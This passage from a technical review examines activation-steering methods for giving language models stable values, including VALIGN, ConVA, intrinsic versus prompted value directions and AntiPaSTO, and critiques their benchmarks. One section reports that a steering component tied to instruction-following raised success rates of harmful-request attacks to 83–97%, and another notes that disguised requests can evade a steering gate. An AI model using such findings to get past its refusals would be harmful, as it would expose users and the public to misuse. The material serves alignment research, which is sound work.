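Triage accuracy held steady or rose by up to 8.2 points in every model, but Llama's scores are suspicious. With VALIGN, Llama scored exactly 50.0% under both temporal framing and vividness. The benchmark includes a second copy of every scenario with the two options swapped, so a model that always picked the first option would be right on exactly one copy of each, scoring 50.0% without ever flipping.

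Two identical scores don't prove that this happened, because a model can get half the questions right in many ways. But Llama's accuracy on role conflicts also fell close to 50%, from 56–65% without VALIGN to 48–55% with it. Llama, which had the largest gain in consistency, is therefore near chance with VALIGN on all five tests that have a right answer.

The answer probabilities are another reason for doubt. Under temporal framing, Llama's flip rate fell by more than half, from 30.2% to 13.3%, but the average change in its answer probabilities fell only from 0.283 to 0.263, on a scale where 0 means no change and 2 a complete reversal. Framing still shifted the probabilities almost as much as before, but the shifts crossed the midpoint less often. We'd expect this if VALIGN had moved many cases away from the midpoint, for example by adding the same push toward one label every time. Under value-tinted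 narration, the average change fell substantially, from 0.399 to 0.206, which is better evidence of real stability in Llama.

A fixed answer can't fully explain the other models' results. Always choosing the same position would keep accuracy at 50% on a benchmark with swapped options, but Qwen reached 71.4% on role conflicts and Mistral exceeded 62% under two framings, so these models still responded to the content of the scenarios. They also gained less consistency than Llama did, at least in percentage points.

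Comparing how often Llama picks the first option before and after steering would show how much of its improvement comes from favoring one position. A more demanding test would change the facts as well as the framing, for example by making one patient's condition critical and the other's trivial. A model with steady values should then change its decision, while a model that always gives the same answer would not.

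VALIGN's accuracy tests cover only the benchmark's own subject matter. They don't measure general knowledge, fluency or the ability to follow instructions, which a deployed model would need to keep. Valentino and colleagues found that their steering had minimal side effects on language modelling in several languages. VALIGN might pass the same check because it edits only one token's hidden state, but its system prompt would accompany every request, including those where urgency should affect the decision.

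## Steering only as much as a value needs: ConVA

VALIGN adds the same vector to every scenario, however strongly the hidden state already expresses the value. ConVA (controlled value vector activation) calculates a separate push for each hidden state and leaves a state unchanged if it already scores high enough on the value. Jin, Li and colleagues designed ConVA (*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, 2025) to make a model favour one chosen value, such as security or tradition, whenever a question involves that value. In the chat version of Llama 2 7B, human raters judged that about 83% of answers favoured the intended value with ConVA, compared with 49% with CAA. The same steering also cut the model's score on a knowledge test almost to guessing level, until the developers added a gate that switches steering off for unrelated inputs.

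### Topic bias in contrastive pairs

To get contrastive texts, the developers first asked GPT-4o for 100 sentences that promote a value and 100 that resist it. For the value of security, the positive sentences often used words like "online", "digital" and "financial", and the negative ones words like "social", "individual" and "policies". Only three words, "public", "personal" and "security", were among the 25 most frequent on both sides.

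A direction computed from these texts separates computer security from social policy as well as safety from risk, so steering along it might make a model mention passwords when someone asks about moving house.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage by deliberately creating a topic imbalance. The study computed directions for ten concepts from two datasets of equal size, one with a natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. With the skewed data, a direction based on averages had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction. Its steering score, which combines expression of the concept, fluency and instruction-following on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Projecting the topic direction out of it raised the score to 0.583, so the topic component accounts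 for the whole loss.

### Matching each negative text to a positive one

Jin and colleagues fixed the problem by using paired texts. GPT-4o first wrote 100 positive texts about many different situations, including statements and questions in the first and third person. It then rewrote each one so that the protagonist did the opposite, keeping the grammar and structure as close to the original as possible. The rewrite also had to justify the protagonist's behaviour. Without that instruction, the negative texts might all have sounded disapproving, and the direction would have represented approval as well as security.

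In the paired texts for security, only 8 of the top 25 words on each side were unique to it, down from 22. "Financial", "family" and "policies" now appeared on both sides. The words that still differed included "safe", "secure" and "peace" on the positive side and "freely" and "unpredictability" on the negative side. These are much closer to what the direction should encode. Directions from the paired texts also gave better control than those from the unpaired texts across the ten Schwartz values.

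Three people checked whether 200 of the texts expressed the value or its opposite, and judged 95% to 99% of them suitable. This check doesn't establish that the two texts in a pair were otherwise alike. The word counts cover only the security value.

Pairing also does not specify what the opposite of a value is. The word "freely" suggests that GPT-4o often contrasted security with freedom. If so, the security direction points partly away from freedom, and contrasting security with recklessness would produce a somewhat different direction.

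Xenos and colleagues remove topic from a direction without matched pairs. They take labelled examples of several concepts and keep only the parts of the direction along which the target concept varies more than the others do. On the skewed data, their method's score fell by 12%, compared with 46% for the uncorrected direction. The method could remove too much for Schwartz's values, because neighbouring values are supposed to have something in common.

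### A classifier instead of an average

CAA subtracts one average from another. ConVA instead trains a linear classifier at each layer to tell the hidden states of positive texts from those of negative ones. For a hidden state e, the classifier computes

P(e) = sigmoid(w · e + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Training sets the weights w (one for each number in the hidden state) and the constant b. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so P(e) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the text expresses the value. The states with P = 0.5 form a flat boundary. The vector w is perpendicular to that boundary and points to the positive side, so scaling it to length 1 gives the value direction:

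v = w / ‖w‖

The two methods can produce nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) reports close agreement between the two directions at every layer, for both honesty and compassion.

When they differ, the classifier's direction isn't necessarily better. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained linear probes to read people's birth years from the hidden states of Llama 2 7B. The most accurate probe on their data was trained without regularisation, a penalty on large weights. But when they replaced the component of one person's hidden state along this probe's direction with another person's, the model's predicted decade was no closer to the second person's than without the edit. With a suitable penalty, the same edit roughly halved the error.

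An unpenalised probe puts very large weights on directions along which the hidden states barely vary, because even a tiny accidental correlation there improves the fit. This can happen even if later layers ignore those directions. Emneby and colleagues studied probes that predict a number, whereas ConVA's classifier sorts texts into two classes. The risk is probably similar, because ConVA fits 4,096 weights to at most 200 texts. ConVA uses the software library scikit-learn, whose logistic regression includes a penalty by default, so it may well have some protection.

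Jin and colleagues tried to check what their directions mean by converting each one into its ten highest-scoring output tokens in Llama 3 8B. The hedonism direction gave "indulge", "treats" and "gourmet", and benevolence gave several forms of "volunteer". Power gave "politician", but also "however", "lifetime" and "ApiController". They attributed the odd characters in some tokens to a display problem, but that can't explain ordinary words such as "however" and "lifetime". They also took the directions from layer 31 of 32, which ConVA leaves unsteered, so the test provides little evidence about the directions ConVA does use.

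### The smallest sufficient push

ConVA replaces e with e + εv, where ε is the smallest push that brings P up to a chosen threshold P₀. The requirement is

sigmoid(w · (e + εv) + b) ≥ P₀

The inverse of the sigmoid is logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). Applying it to both sides gives

w · e + ε(w · v) + b ≥ logit(P₀)

Because v is w scaled to length 1, w · v equals ‖w‖, which is positive. Dividing by it keeps the inequality the same way round, so the smallest ε that works is

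ε = (logit(P₀) − w · e − b) / (w · v)

If P(e) already meets the threshold, ConVA sets ε to zero. Here is an example with two-dimensional states, using w = (3, 4), b = −5, e = (1, 0.5) and P₀ = 0.9:

- The length of w is 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8) and w · v = 5.
- Before steering, w · e + b = 3 + 2 − 5 = 0, so P(e) = 0.5.
- Since logit(0.9) = ln 9 ≈ 2.197, the push is ε = 2.197 / 5 ≈ 0.44.
- The new state is about (1.26, 0.85), which has P = 0.9.

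The state (2, 1) already has P ≈ 0.99, so ConVA would not change it. The state (0, 0) has P ≈ 0.007 and needs a push of 1.44. CAA would move all three by the same amount. An edit in any direction other than v would have to be longer to reach the threshold, because v is perpendicular to the boundary.

The formula is older than ConVA, which adds the paired texts and the gate. *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the formula to add or remove properties such as toxicity and positive sentiment. On a set of especially toxic prompts, it lowered the average toxicity of Llama 2 7B's replies from 0.181 to 0.088, while activation addition, which pushes by a fixed amount, lowered it only to 0.162.

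ConVA makes the smallest push that meets the threshold P₀, but someone still has to choose P₀, and that choice affects the steering strength. For Llama 2 7B, Jin and colleagues set it between 0.88 (conformity) and 0.975 (security), but their general rule allows values up to 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. In the example, that maximum would raise ε from 0.44 to about 6.9. The practical gain is that users choose one number per value instead of one for every layer.

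### Layers and the gate

ConVA steers the hidden states of all tokens at every layer where the classifier is right on more than 90% of test texts, except the last five layers. Steering those tended to make the text less fluent. Jin and colleagues suggest that these layers have finished processing the value and are mainly arranging the output words.

That leaves up to 27 layers in Llama 2 7B, and each receives states that the earlier layers have changed. If P has dropped below the threshold again, ConVA pushes again. ConVA minimizes the push within each layer but doesn't limit the total across layers.

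A separate classifier g, the gate, scores how closely an input x relates to the value, and ConVA steers only if g(x) is above a threshold g₀. The method needs this gate because the direction's own classifier has learned only from texts for or against the value. A question about astronomy is neither, so that classifier could give it any score, and a score below P₀ would trigger steering.

For g, Jin and colleagues used the value detector from *Adam-Smith at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Schroter, Dementieva and Groh, 2023), which won a competition to identify the values behind arguments. Users mostly ask questions, which may look quite different from arguments. Judging by the thresholds, the detector may fit some values poorly. For achievement g₀ is 0.6, but for hedonism it is 0.007, so a question counts as relevant to hedonism even if the detector gives it a score close to zero. Jin and colleagues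 don't explain how they chose these thresholds. If they tuned them on the test questions, the gate will be less accurate on new ones.

### How well it controls ten values

For each of Schwartz's ten values, GPT-4o wrote 100 questions that set the value against something else, such as whether to attend industry events if it means missing family gatherings. GPT-4o also judged whether each answer favoured the value. The control success rate is the share of answers that did.

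Jin and colleagues compared ConVA with prompting, CAA and fine-tuning. ConVA had the highest control success on Llama 2 7B, with an average relative gain of 29.6%. GPT-4o classified at least 97% of the steered answers as grammatical for every value. They report average gains of 13.8% to 98.5% on other models, including Mistral 7B and versions of Qwen2.5 with up to 72 billion parameters.

Three human raters then scored 100 answers from each method, ten for each value. The table gives the share of answers that each rater judged to favour the value and the share that each judged fluent.

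| Method | Favoured the value | Fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.30, 0.40, 0.43 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.99 |
| CAA | 0.49, 0.52, 0.47 | 0.86, 0.86, 0.85 |
| ConVA | 0.79, 0.87, 0.83 | 1.00, 0.99, 1.00 |

The raters' majority verdict on control matched GPT-4o's for 94% of the answers, so GPT-4o seems to be a reliable judge of this narrow question. The bigger worry is that GPT-4o also wrote the training texts and the test questions. If its concept of security is skewed, the direction and the test will be skewed in the same way, and the raters saw only questions that GPT-4o had written.

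The form of the questions is also a problem. Jin and colleagues print ten of the achievement questions, and in all ten a "yes" favours achievement. One is "Should Grace choose to publish a bestselling novel instead of writing for personal fulfillment?" Steering that merely made the model more agreeable would do well on questions like this. Agreeableness is unlikely to explain the whole result, since the training pairs have nothing obvious to do with agreeing, but asking each question the other way round would have settled it.

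The alternatives were also weaker than they could have been. The prompt contained the statement "You have a high level of hedonism", a definition of hedonism and the question, but no instruction to choose accordingly. Llama 2 tends to answer dilemmas with a list of pros and cons or advice to find a balance, which doesn't count as favouring the value. Some of ConVA's advantage may therefore come from getting the model to take a side at all. When Xenos and colleagues instructed three models to focus on a concept, the instruction worked better than every steering method, including their own, on their open-ended test.

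Fine-tuning scored 70.3% below ConVA, but it used a different dataset. The comparison can't show whether the method or the data made the difference.

Control was weakest for power, both under ConVA and under the other methods. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that the model itself limits control, for example because of its training data. A poor value direction could also be the cause. In Qwen2.5 14B, training on 80 of the 100 pairs made no difference for hedonism or stimulation, but it lowered control success for achievement and power by about 13% to 40%. If removing 20 pairs can lower success that much, 100 pairs may not be enough for these two values either.

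### Prompts that oppose the value

In the test most relevant to a stable value direction, Jin and colleagues told Llama 2 7B to play someone who violates a value, then used ConVA to steer it toward that value. ConVA controlled the answers about as well as it did without the role-play prompt. A prompt supporting the value improved the results only slightly.

How ConVA calculates its push helps explain this. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the hostile prompt moves a hidden state from (1, 0.5) to (0, 0). ConVA raises ε from 0.44 to 1.44, so the state reaches P = 0.9 with or without the prompt. A fixed push would leave the second state at a much lower P than the first. But P measures only one direction, and ConVA does not undo the prompt's other changes to the hidden state.

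Herbster and colleagues found similar resistance in two much larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B. When system prompts told the models to be dishonest or dismissive, steering restored much of the lost honesty and compassion. Fixed pushes also did this. Adjusting the push mainly helped the models keep more of their general abilities and repeat themselves less in long conversations than fixed pushes did.

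Resisting the prompt is useful when the prompt is an attack. But ConVA cannot distinguish an attack from a novelist's request for a reckless character's dialogue, so it would push that character toward caution too.

### The same pairs with other steering methods

In *VISPA*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compare ConVA's push with simpler ones more fairly. Their system picks six values relevant to a question, steers a small Llama model to write a comment for each, and has another model combine the comments. They built pairs in ConVA's style for 31 values, then used the same pairs to steer in three ways: with ConVA's classifier and push, with a mean-difference direction, and with a direction found by PCA.

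Steering with ConVA produced gibberish in 0.7% of comments, compared with 11.9% for the mean difference and 6.8% for PCA. However, 17.3% of its output was repetitive, compared with 15.3% for the mean difference and 0.3% for PCA. Jin and colleagues had asked GPT-4o to consider only whether an answer was grammatical, so their fluency scores may not have reflected repetition.

PCA, not ConVA, expressed values best on the test that measured how many of the values relevant to a situation appeared in the final answer. It came out ahead with six of the seven models that combined the comments, and results were about level with the seventh. No method led consistently on the other tests. Zheng and colleagues used fixed strengths for the two simpler methods, so better tuning might also have reduced the gibberish those methods produced.

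The ConVA paper includes a control that VALIGN lacked, in which random directions replace the value directions. This reduced coverage of the relevant values from 30–38% to 12–27%, so the choice of direction matters.

### What a gate can and cannot protect

Jin and colleagues measured side effects using the jurisprudence, global facts, astronomy and business ethics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The table shows Llama 2 7B's average accuracy.

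| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 0.476 |
| ConVA without the gate | 0.272 |
| ConVA with the gate | 0.455 |

Each question has four options, so guessing would score 0.25. Without the gate, steering wiped out nearly everything the model knew about these subjects, even though the push at each layer was as small as the threshold allowed. CAA hardly changed a similar score in Panickssery's experiments, which steered one layer at a time with small multipliers. The difference could well come from steering up to 27 layers.

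The gate recovered about 90% of the loss. The model runs unchanged when the gate stays closed, so the remaining loss must come from questions that opened it, apparently by mistake. If the average loss on those questions was the same as the average loss without the gate, the gate opened for roughly one question in ten. But business ethics is an odd choice for a subject unrelated to all ten values, and some of its questions may have opened the gate for good reason.

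The gate does not protect answers to questions that involve the value. Someone deciding between a fixed and a variable mortgage is asking about security, but also needs correct arithmetic and accurate facts about interest rates. ConVA would steer the whole answer. The score of 0.272 gives reason to worry that the answer would be less accurate, and Jin and colleagues tested knowledge only on subjects where they expected the gate to stay closed. Steering toward one value can also shift related ones, as Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) note in *VIAS*.

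Herbster and colleagues limit the damage within an answer by pushing a token's hidden state only if it falls on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary. ConVA makes a similar check with a stricter standard, so it would push a state with P = 0.7 up to about 0.9 even though that state is already on the right side. Lowering P₀ would leave more of these states unchanged but would probably somewhat weaken control.

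An attacker could also get around the gate by disguising a request's connection to the value. If the request scores below g₀, it gets no steering. The hostile role-play doesn't test this, because its questions were still plainly about the value.

Even a perfect gate would only detect that a value is relevant, not whether it should take priority. One achievement question is whether to put high performance at work first "even if it means neglecting my physical and mental health", and advice to do so counts as a success for ConVA. The test has no questions where the right answer goes against the value, so a model that favoured achievement regardless of harm would get a perfect score.

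## The model's own values and values it is told to have

GPT-4o wrote the texts used to compute ConVA's directions, and VALIGN's direction came from the steered model's own account of its criteria. Researchers can also tell a model to hold a value and record how its hidden states change. But if the model is told to value tradition, the change may reflect both tradition and the fact that the model is following an instruction. A direction computed from that change could represent both.

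In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (ICML 2026), Han, Lim and colleagues tried to separate intrinsic value expression, which a model shows unprompted as a result of its training, from prompted value expression, which it shows when instructed to express a value. The directions for the two overlapped considerably, but the prompted ones also contained a general push to follow instructions. That push was strong enough to make models comply with harmful requests.

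### Two directions for each value

Han and colleagues collected 26,334 opening messages from real conversations with chatbots, all relevant to Schwartz's values. They had their models answer these messages both with an empty system prompt and with one that told the model to prioritise a value and defined that value. They used 500 variants of the instruction so that the results would not depend on a single wording.

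GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers into those that expressed the value and those that didn't. Its labels matched those of human annotators 91.5% of the time. The researchers averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of each answer and computed a mean-difference direction separately for each condition.

The intrinsic direction comes from answers given without an instruction, and the prompted direction comes from answers given with an instruction to show the value. Both the positive and negative answers in the prompted contrast came with that instruction, and the positive ones are those where the model followed it, so the prompted direction very likely contains some obedience.

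The intrinsic contrast has a different weakness, because without an instruction, whether an answer expresses achievement depends heavily on the question. In the example Han and colleagues print, the positive answer responds to "How can I increase my salary?" and the negative answer responds to a question about how to stop tying self-worth to productivity. ConVA's matched pairs were meant to prevent this kind of topic mismatch.

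Calling a direction "intrinsic" also doesn't mean that the model holds the value. Han and colleagues computed an intrinsic direction for power as well as one for benevolence. Each captures how the model's answers differ when they happen to express that value, so we can't use these directions to determine which of the two values the model would put first.

### What the two directions share

The researchers project one direction out of the other to find out what it adds. Suppose the intrinsic direction is (3, 1) and the prompted one is (3, −1), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.8. Projecting the prompted direction out of the intrinsic one leaves (0.6, 1.8), which is 60% as long as the original. If steering with this remainder still works, the intrinsic direction contains something useful that the prompted one lacks.

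A second tool, singular value decomposition (SVD), finds the axis that the two directions have most in common. In the toy case this shared axis is (1, 0), halfway between them. The perpendicular axis, (0, 1), represents their difference. One end counts as unique to the intrinsic direction and the other as unique to the prompted one, so moving toward one end means moving away from the other.

Han and colleagues used these axes to classify individual neurons. Each neuron in a layer's MLP (the part that processes every token separately) adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by how active the neuron is. Han and colleagues projected these vectors onto the plane of the two directions and kept the 15% with the largest projections. They assigned a neuron to an axis if its projection lay within 30 degrees of that axis.

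Shared neurons outnumbered both unique kinds at every threshold tested. A random vector would be equally likely to fall into any of the three groups, so this is good evidence that the overlap is real. The ten shared axes also roughly follow Schwartz's circle, while the axes of difference do not. But an automated method for explaining neurons found a value-related meaning in only 5% to 9% of those selected, so most are called "value neurons" only because of their geometry.

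### Strength on questionnaires and in free text

The main steering test used Schwartz's questionnaire, in which respondents rate how similar they are to the people described. The table shows how much steering raised Qwen2.5 7B's scores, averaged over ten values and five languages. All the directions came from English text. The steering strength was 4, the highest that lowered the model's score on the MMLU knowledge test by less than 5 points.

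| Direction | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free-form answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, with the prompted direction projected out | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, with the intrinsic direction projected out | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the prompted direction was stronger than the intrinsic one. It kept 73% of its effect after the projection, while the intrinsic direction kept 27%. Han and colleagues conclude that the prompted direction encodes additional information, which probably explains its greater strength.

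In the free-form answers, though, the two directions were about equally strong, and each kept about half its effect. The prompted direction's advantage on the questionnaire may therefore come largely from the format. On a questionnaire, the model chooses a description of itself, which is close to what the persona instructions behind the prompted direction required. The steering formula also multiplies the raw difference by α, as CAA does, so a longer direction changes the hidden states more at the same α.

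The ranking of the two directions wasn't stable in Llama 3.1 8B either. On the English questionnaire, the prompted direction did better at α = 2 (+1.73 against +1.22) but worse at α = 4 (+1.02 against +1.54). At the higher strength, both directions lowered the scores in Chinese and Korean. In the much smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B, English directions lowered the questionnaire scores in most other languages.

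A test on the MACHIAVELLI benchmark's text-based games suggests that the directions affect the model's choices as well as how it describes itself. Steering Qwen2.5 7B toward power raised its power-seeking score by 11.3% with the prompted direction and 6.6% with the intrinsic one. Steering with either benevolence direction lowered the score by about 3%.

Han and colleagues also trained classifiers like ConVA's on the same hidden states. The classifiers separated the two kinds of answer very well, but steering along their weights worked less well than steering along the mean difference. For Qwen2.5 7B's intrinsic directions, the gain was 1.72 points with the classifier weights and 2.41 with the mean difference.

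### Variety of wording

Han and colleagues report that intrinsic steering produces more varied answers than prompted steering. One of their measures, Distinct-2, divides the number of different two-word sequences in the answers by the total number of two-word sequences. In Qwen2.5 7B it was 0.362 with intrinsic steering and 0.342 with prompted steering, and in Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.371 and 0.319. The differences are modest, and a version of the measure that adjusts for length gave 0.298 for both kinds of steering in Qwen.

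The contrast was much sharper after the projection, at 0.402 for the remainder of the intrinsic direction and 0.203 for the remainder of the prompted one. When the researchers steered toward achievement, the prompted remainder made the model repeat words such as "achieve", "excellence" and "goal". With the intrinsic remainder, the model frequently used words such as "provide" and "consider".

They interpret the intrinsic direction as expressing a value through a wider range of situations. Some of that range may just be topic leakage. The remainder of the intrinsic benevolence direction promotes the words "topics", "discussing", "romantic" and "outdoor", which could make answers more varied without making them kinder. The weak effect of the intrinsic remainders on value scores fits this explanation.

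How narrow prompted steering is also depends on how the prompts are written. Han and colleagues wrote a second set that described behaviour without naming the value. For achievement, they described the model as tending to seek out difficult tasks. Distinct-2 rose from 0.280 with the original prompts to 0.348, about the same as the 0.346 for intrinsic steering in the same test. On the length-adjusted measure, the new prompts closed 78% of the gap between prompted and intrinsic steering.

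The paper calls this a "slight recovery" and treats narrowness as a fundamental property of steering based on instructions. Its figures for the generated text, however, suggest that the wording of the prompts caused most of the problem. The words that each direction promotes when converted straight into output probabilities support the paper's view better. Their spread (normalised entropy) was 0.141 with the original prompts and only 0.159 with the new ones, against 0.313 for the intrinsic directions.

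### The push to obey

Subtracting the intrinsic direction from the prompted one gives a difference vector for each value. The ten difference vectors had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.476, far above the level expected by chance, so the prompted directions share a component that doesn't depend on which value the prompt names. If an instruction only added more of the named value, the difference vectors for power and benevolence would have little in common.

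Han and colleagues suspected it was compliance with the system prompt. They tested this by giving the model harmful requests, with system prompts that encouraged it to answer. The table shows the attack success rate before and after steering along the average difference vector.

| Model and set of requests | System prompt only | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | 13.3% | 97.2% |
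| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 23.8% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AdvBench | 27.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HarmBench | 52.4% | 83.0% |

The direction could work by strengthening obedience or by weakening refusal, and these results don't show which. But it also helped models follow instructions about grammatical gender in translation, where there was nothing to refuse, so it must do more than weaken refusal. It barely helped with strict JSON formatting, which Han and colleagues attribute to the limits of the models' abilities.

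A developer who computes a benevolence direction from prompts may therefore also make the model easier to misuse. The size of this effect is unclear because the attack test used the average difference vector by itself, and an ordinary prompted value direction contains only part of that vector.

### AntiPaSTO: learning to steer from two words

The strongest case for using prompts as training data comes from *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026), in which a method trained only on persona prompts gave better control than the prompts themselves. The two prompts in each of its 800 training pairs differ only in whether they contain the word "honest" or "dishonest". For example, a pair might tell the model "You are honest" or "You are dishonest" and then ask for the capital of France.

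Clark takes the hidden states at the end of an honest prompt and a dishonest one, before the model answers. About 95% of the two states is the same. Clark reasons that if the honest prompt would lead to "Paris" and the dishonest one to "Berlin", some of the information that determines the answer must be in the part that differs. Some may also be in the hidden states of earlier tokens, which the method doesn't use.

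For training, people supply only two words and a set of templates. They don't have to label one output as better than another, and the model generates no outputs during training. In CAA, by contrast, someone has to mark which answer in each pair shows the behaviour.

AntiPaSTO temporarily changes the matrices through which each layer writes to the hidden states, instead of adding a vector to those states. SVD splits such a matrix into input directions, output directions and a strength for each pair, and AntiPaSTO learns how far to rotate the input directions and adjust the strengths for a given α. At α = 0 the model is unchanged. This stretches the usual meaning of steering because it changes the weights, but an operator can still switch it on and off.

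**The training objective.** Let d be the difference between the "honest" and "dishonest" hidden states in the original model. Let δ₊ and δ₋ be the changes in that difference when α is +1 and −1. The core of the objective is to make this product as negative as possible:

a = cos(δ₊, d) · cos(δ₋, d)

If the two cosines are 0.8 and −0.7, a is −0.56, which training rewards. If both settings change the difference in the same way, with cosines of 0.8 and 0.7, a is +0.56. Another factor in the formula favours changes that stay within a small set of relevant dimensions.

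The objective gives no reward for a push that moves both states equally far toward honesty, because the difference between them stays the same. Instead, it rewards making the model more sensitive to the words "honest" and "dishonest" at one setting and less sensitive at the other. This doesn't guarantee any effect on a question that contains neither word, so the tests on unseen dilemmas matter a great deal.

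**The coherence constraint.** Without a limit, training could push the hidden states apart until the model produced nonsense. Clark therefore limits how much probability steering can move from some next tokens to others. The limit is

θ = 0.3 √(H + 0.1)

where H is the entropy of the original prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. When the model is certain (H = 0), steering can move about 9.5% of the probability without penalty. At H = 2 it can move about 43%. Beyond the limit, the penalty rises steeply. A further constraint requires the model's preference between two answers to rise at one setting of α and fall at the other.

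Swapping δ₊ and δ₋ leaves the product unchanged, so training can't determine which sign gives the honest setting, and the answer can differ between random seeds. Clark identifies the honest sign after training by checking the model's behaviour on a small validation set. This check requires some knowledge of which answers are honest, but only enough to choose between two signs.

### The test on unseen dilemmas

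Clark tested the method on 1,360 everyday dilemmas from the DailyDilemmas benchmark, such as whether to report a colleague who uses company resources for a private project. The model answers yes or no, and the benchmark's annotations list which values favour each action. Clark added 40 control questions, on topics such as mathematics and favourite colours, whose answers should not change under honesty steering.

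Here a flip is a change of answer caused by steering, so flips in the right direction are a success. In FRAGILE, where only the wording changed, every flip was a failure. Clark's steering F1 combines three counts:

- net = correct flips − wrong flips, or 0 if that is negative
- precision = net / (net + flips on control questions)
- recall = net / number of honesty questions
- F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

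Suppose steering flips the model's answers to 30 of 100 honesty questions the right way and 5 the wrong way, and also flips its answers to 25 control questions. The net improvement is 25 answers, precision is 0.5 and recall is 0.25, which gives an F1 of 0.33, or 33 on the paper's scale. The actual score also weights each flip by the model's original confidence and includes a correction based on the answer probabilities.

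AntiPaSTO scored 31.2 on Gemma 3 1B, while simple instructions to be honest or dishonest scored 4.5. The paper's abstract reports this 6.9-fold advantage, but prompts engineered by GPT-4o-mini scored 13.0, which reduces the advantage to 2.4-fold. The score of 31.2 is also uncertain, because the full method scored only 21.4 on the same model in the tests that removed one component at a time. Without the coherence constraint, it scored 5.2 in those tests.

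The score doesn't show how often AntiPaSTO changed answers that shouldn't depend on honesty, such as whether the model chooses blue over red. AntiPaSTO flipped 29.9% of the honesty questions, with only 1.9% going the wrong way, but it also flipped 47.0% of these control questions. Simple prompting flipped 13.4% of the control questions.

OLMo 3 7B Think had a similar problem. From one end of the steering range to the other, its average score moved by 0.8 on honesty questions and by 1.6 on arbitrary preferences. Steering evidently changes something broader than honesty. A simple bias toward "yes" probably isn't the whole explanation, because it would cause many wrong flips where honesty calls for a "no", and wrong flips were rare. However, they would also be rare if most of the dilemmas put honesty on the "yes" side.

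Clark trained separate versions for five other values. The table gives steering F1 on Gemma 3 1B, with the standard deviation over three random seeds.

| Value | AntiPaSTO | Engineered prompt | Simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 31.2 ± 5.3 | 13.0 | 4.5 |
| Ambition | 8.9 ± 5.3 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| Courage | 7.3 ± 9.5 | 13.0 | 4.6 |
| Friendliness | 12.8 ± 15.1 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Responsibility | 14.4 ± 3.0 | 12.4 | 8.4 |
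| Tradition | 8.3 ± 4.4 | 3.4 | 1.4 |

AntiPaSTO has the highest average for every value except courage. With three seeds and this much variation, however, honesty is the only convincing win.

### Where AntiPaSTO fails

With default settings, the method beat simple prompting on five models of up to 4 billion parameters, but the score fell to 5.5 on Gemma 3 4B. Most attempts on larger models failed. The best run on Gemma 3 12B scored 43.9, against 17.2 for prompting, and flipped 67.9% of the control questions. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best run scored 9.4, against 19.9 for prompting.

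Training history seems to matter as well as size. AntiPaSTO had no effect on the base version of OLMo 3 7B, which had not learned to follow instructions. Clark suggests this may be because the method works by changing how the model responds to instructions. The version trained for reasoning scored 6.4, and the version trained for chat and safety scored 0.3.

Even an example that Clark chose as a clean demonstration is unconvincing. In it, OLMo 3 7B Think has to decide whether to tell a white lie to its boss. Its score is 1.125 at the honest setting, 0.625 without steering and 1.000 at the dishonest setting, and it answers "yes" every time. Steering in either direction raised the score, although Clark describes the changes as monotonic.

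### Can a direction be more stable than its prompts?

These results bear on a natural objection to steering with prompted directions, which is that prompts are unreliable, so a direction drawn from them can be no more stable than they are. On this view, if telling a model to be honest has unpredictable effects, the resulting hidden states should be unpredictable too.

Averaging across 500 wordings largely cancels the quirks of single prompts, provided that they don't all skew the result the same way. The resulting direction is fixed, so it doesn't change when a user words a question differently. The English directions that worked in four other languages on Qwen2.5 7B must have captured more than the wording of English prompts.

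But averaging can't remove what all the prompts have in common. All 500 variants contained an instruction about what to value, so we'd expect a push to obey to survive the averaging. The experiment with prompts that didn't name the value also supports this objection, since rewriting the whole set noticeably changed how the steered model wrote. Clark accepts part of the objection, noting that AntiPaSTO still depends on the design of its contrasting prompts.

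The objection does not always hold, though, because unreliable prompts can evidently contain a usable signal. In OLMo 3 7B Think, instructions to be honest and to be dishonest both lowered the honesty score, from 0.3 to −0.4. AntiPaSTO, trained on the same two words, moved the score in opposite directions at its two settings.

Extracting that signal required optimisation. Activation addition, which uses a similar contrast without training, scored 0 on Gemma 3 1B. A learned intervention can outperform its prompts, but its effects vary between training runs. Clark found that F1 typically varied by 5 to 7 points between random seeds. Some questions were easier to steer toward honesty than away from it, or the reverse, but only 8% of them were easier to steer in the same direction across seeds.

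Neither study measured how often a steered model's decisions change when only the framing changes. A direct test would split the prompts into two differently worded sets and compute a direction from each. If the objection is right, the two directions should have a low cosine similarity, or steering with them should produce different decisions on the same reframed cases.

When a model has to keep its values under a hostile system prompt, obedience may be a bigger problem than wording. Steering with a prompted direction for security pushes the model toward security, but also toward obeying the system prompt, which might contain an instruction to ignore security. An intrinsic direction should push less toward obedience. ConVA's role-play test, in which the system prompt opposed the value, would be a good way to compare the two directions.

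## From recognising a value to choosing by it

Even when a direction separates texts that express a value from texts that don't, pushing hidden states along it often doesn't change what the model decides, although value steering assumes it will. Hidden states contain much information that has little effect on the output, and a direction can pick up this information. In one study of language-model agents, when an agent chose a worse action, a classifier could usually identify the better one from the hidden states.

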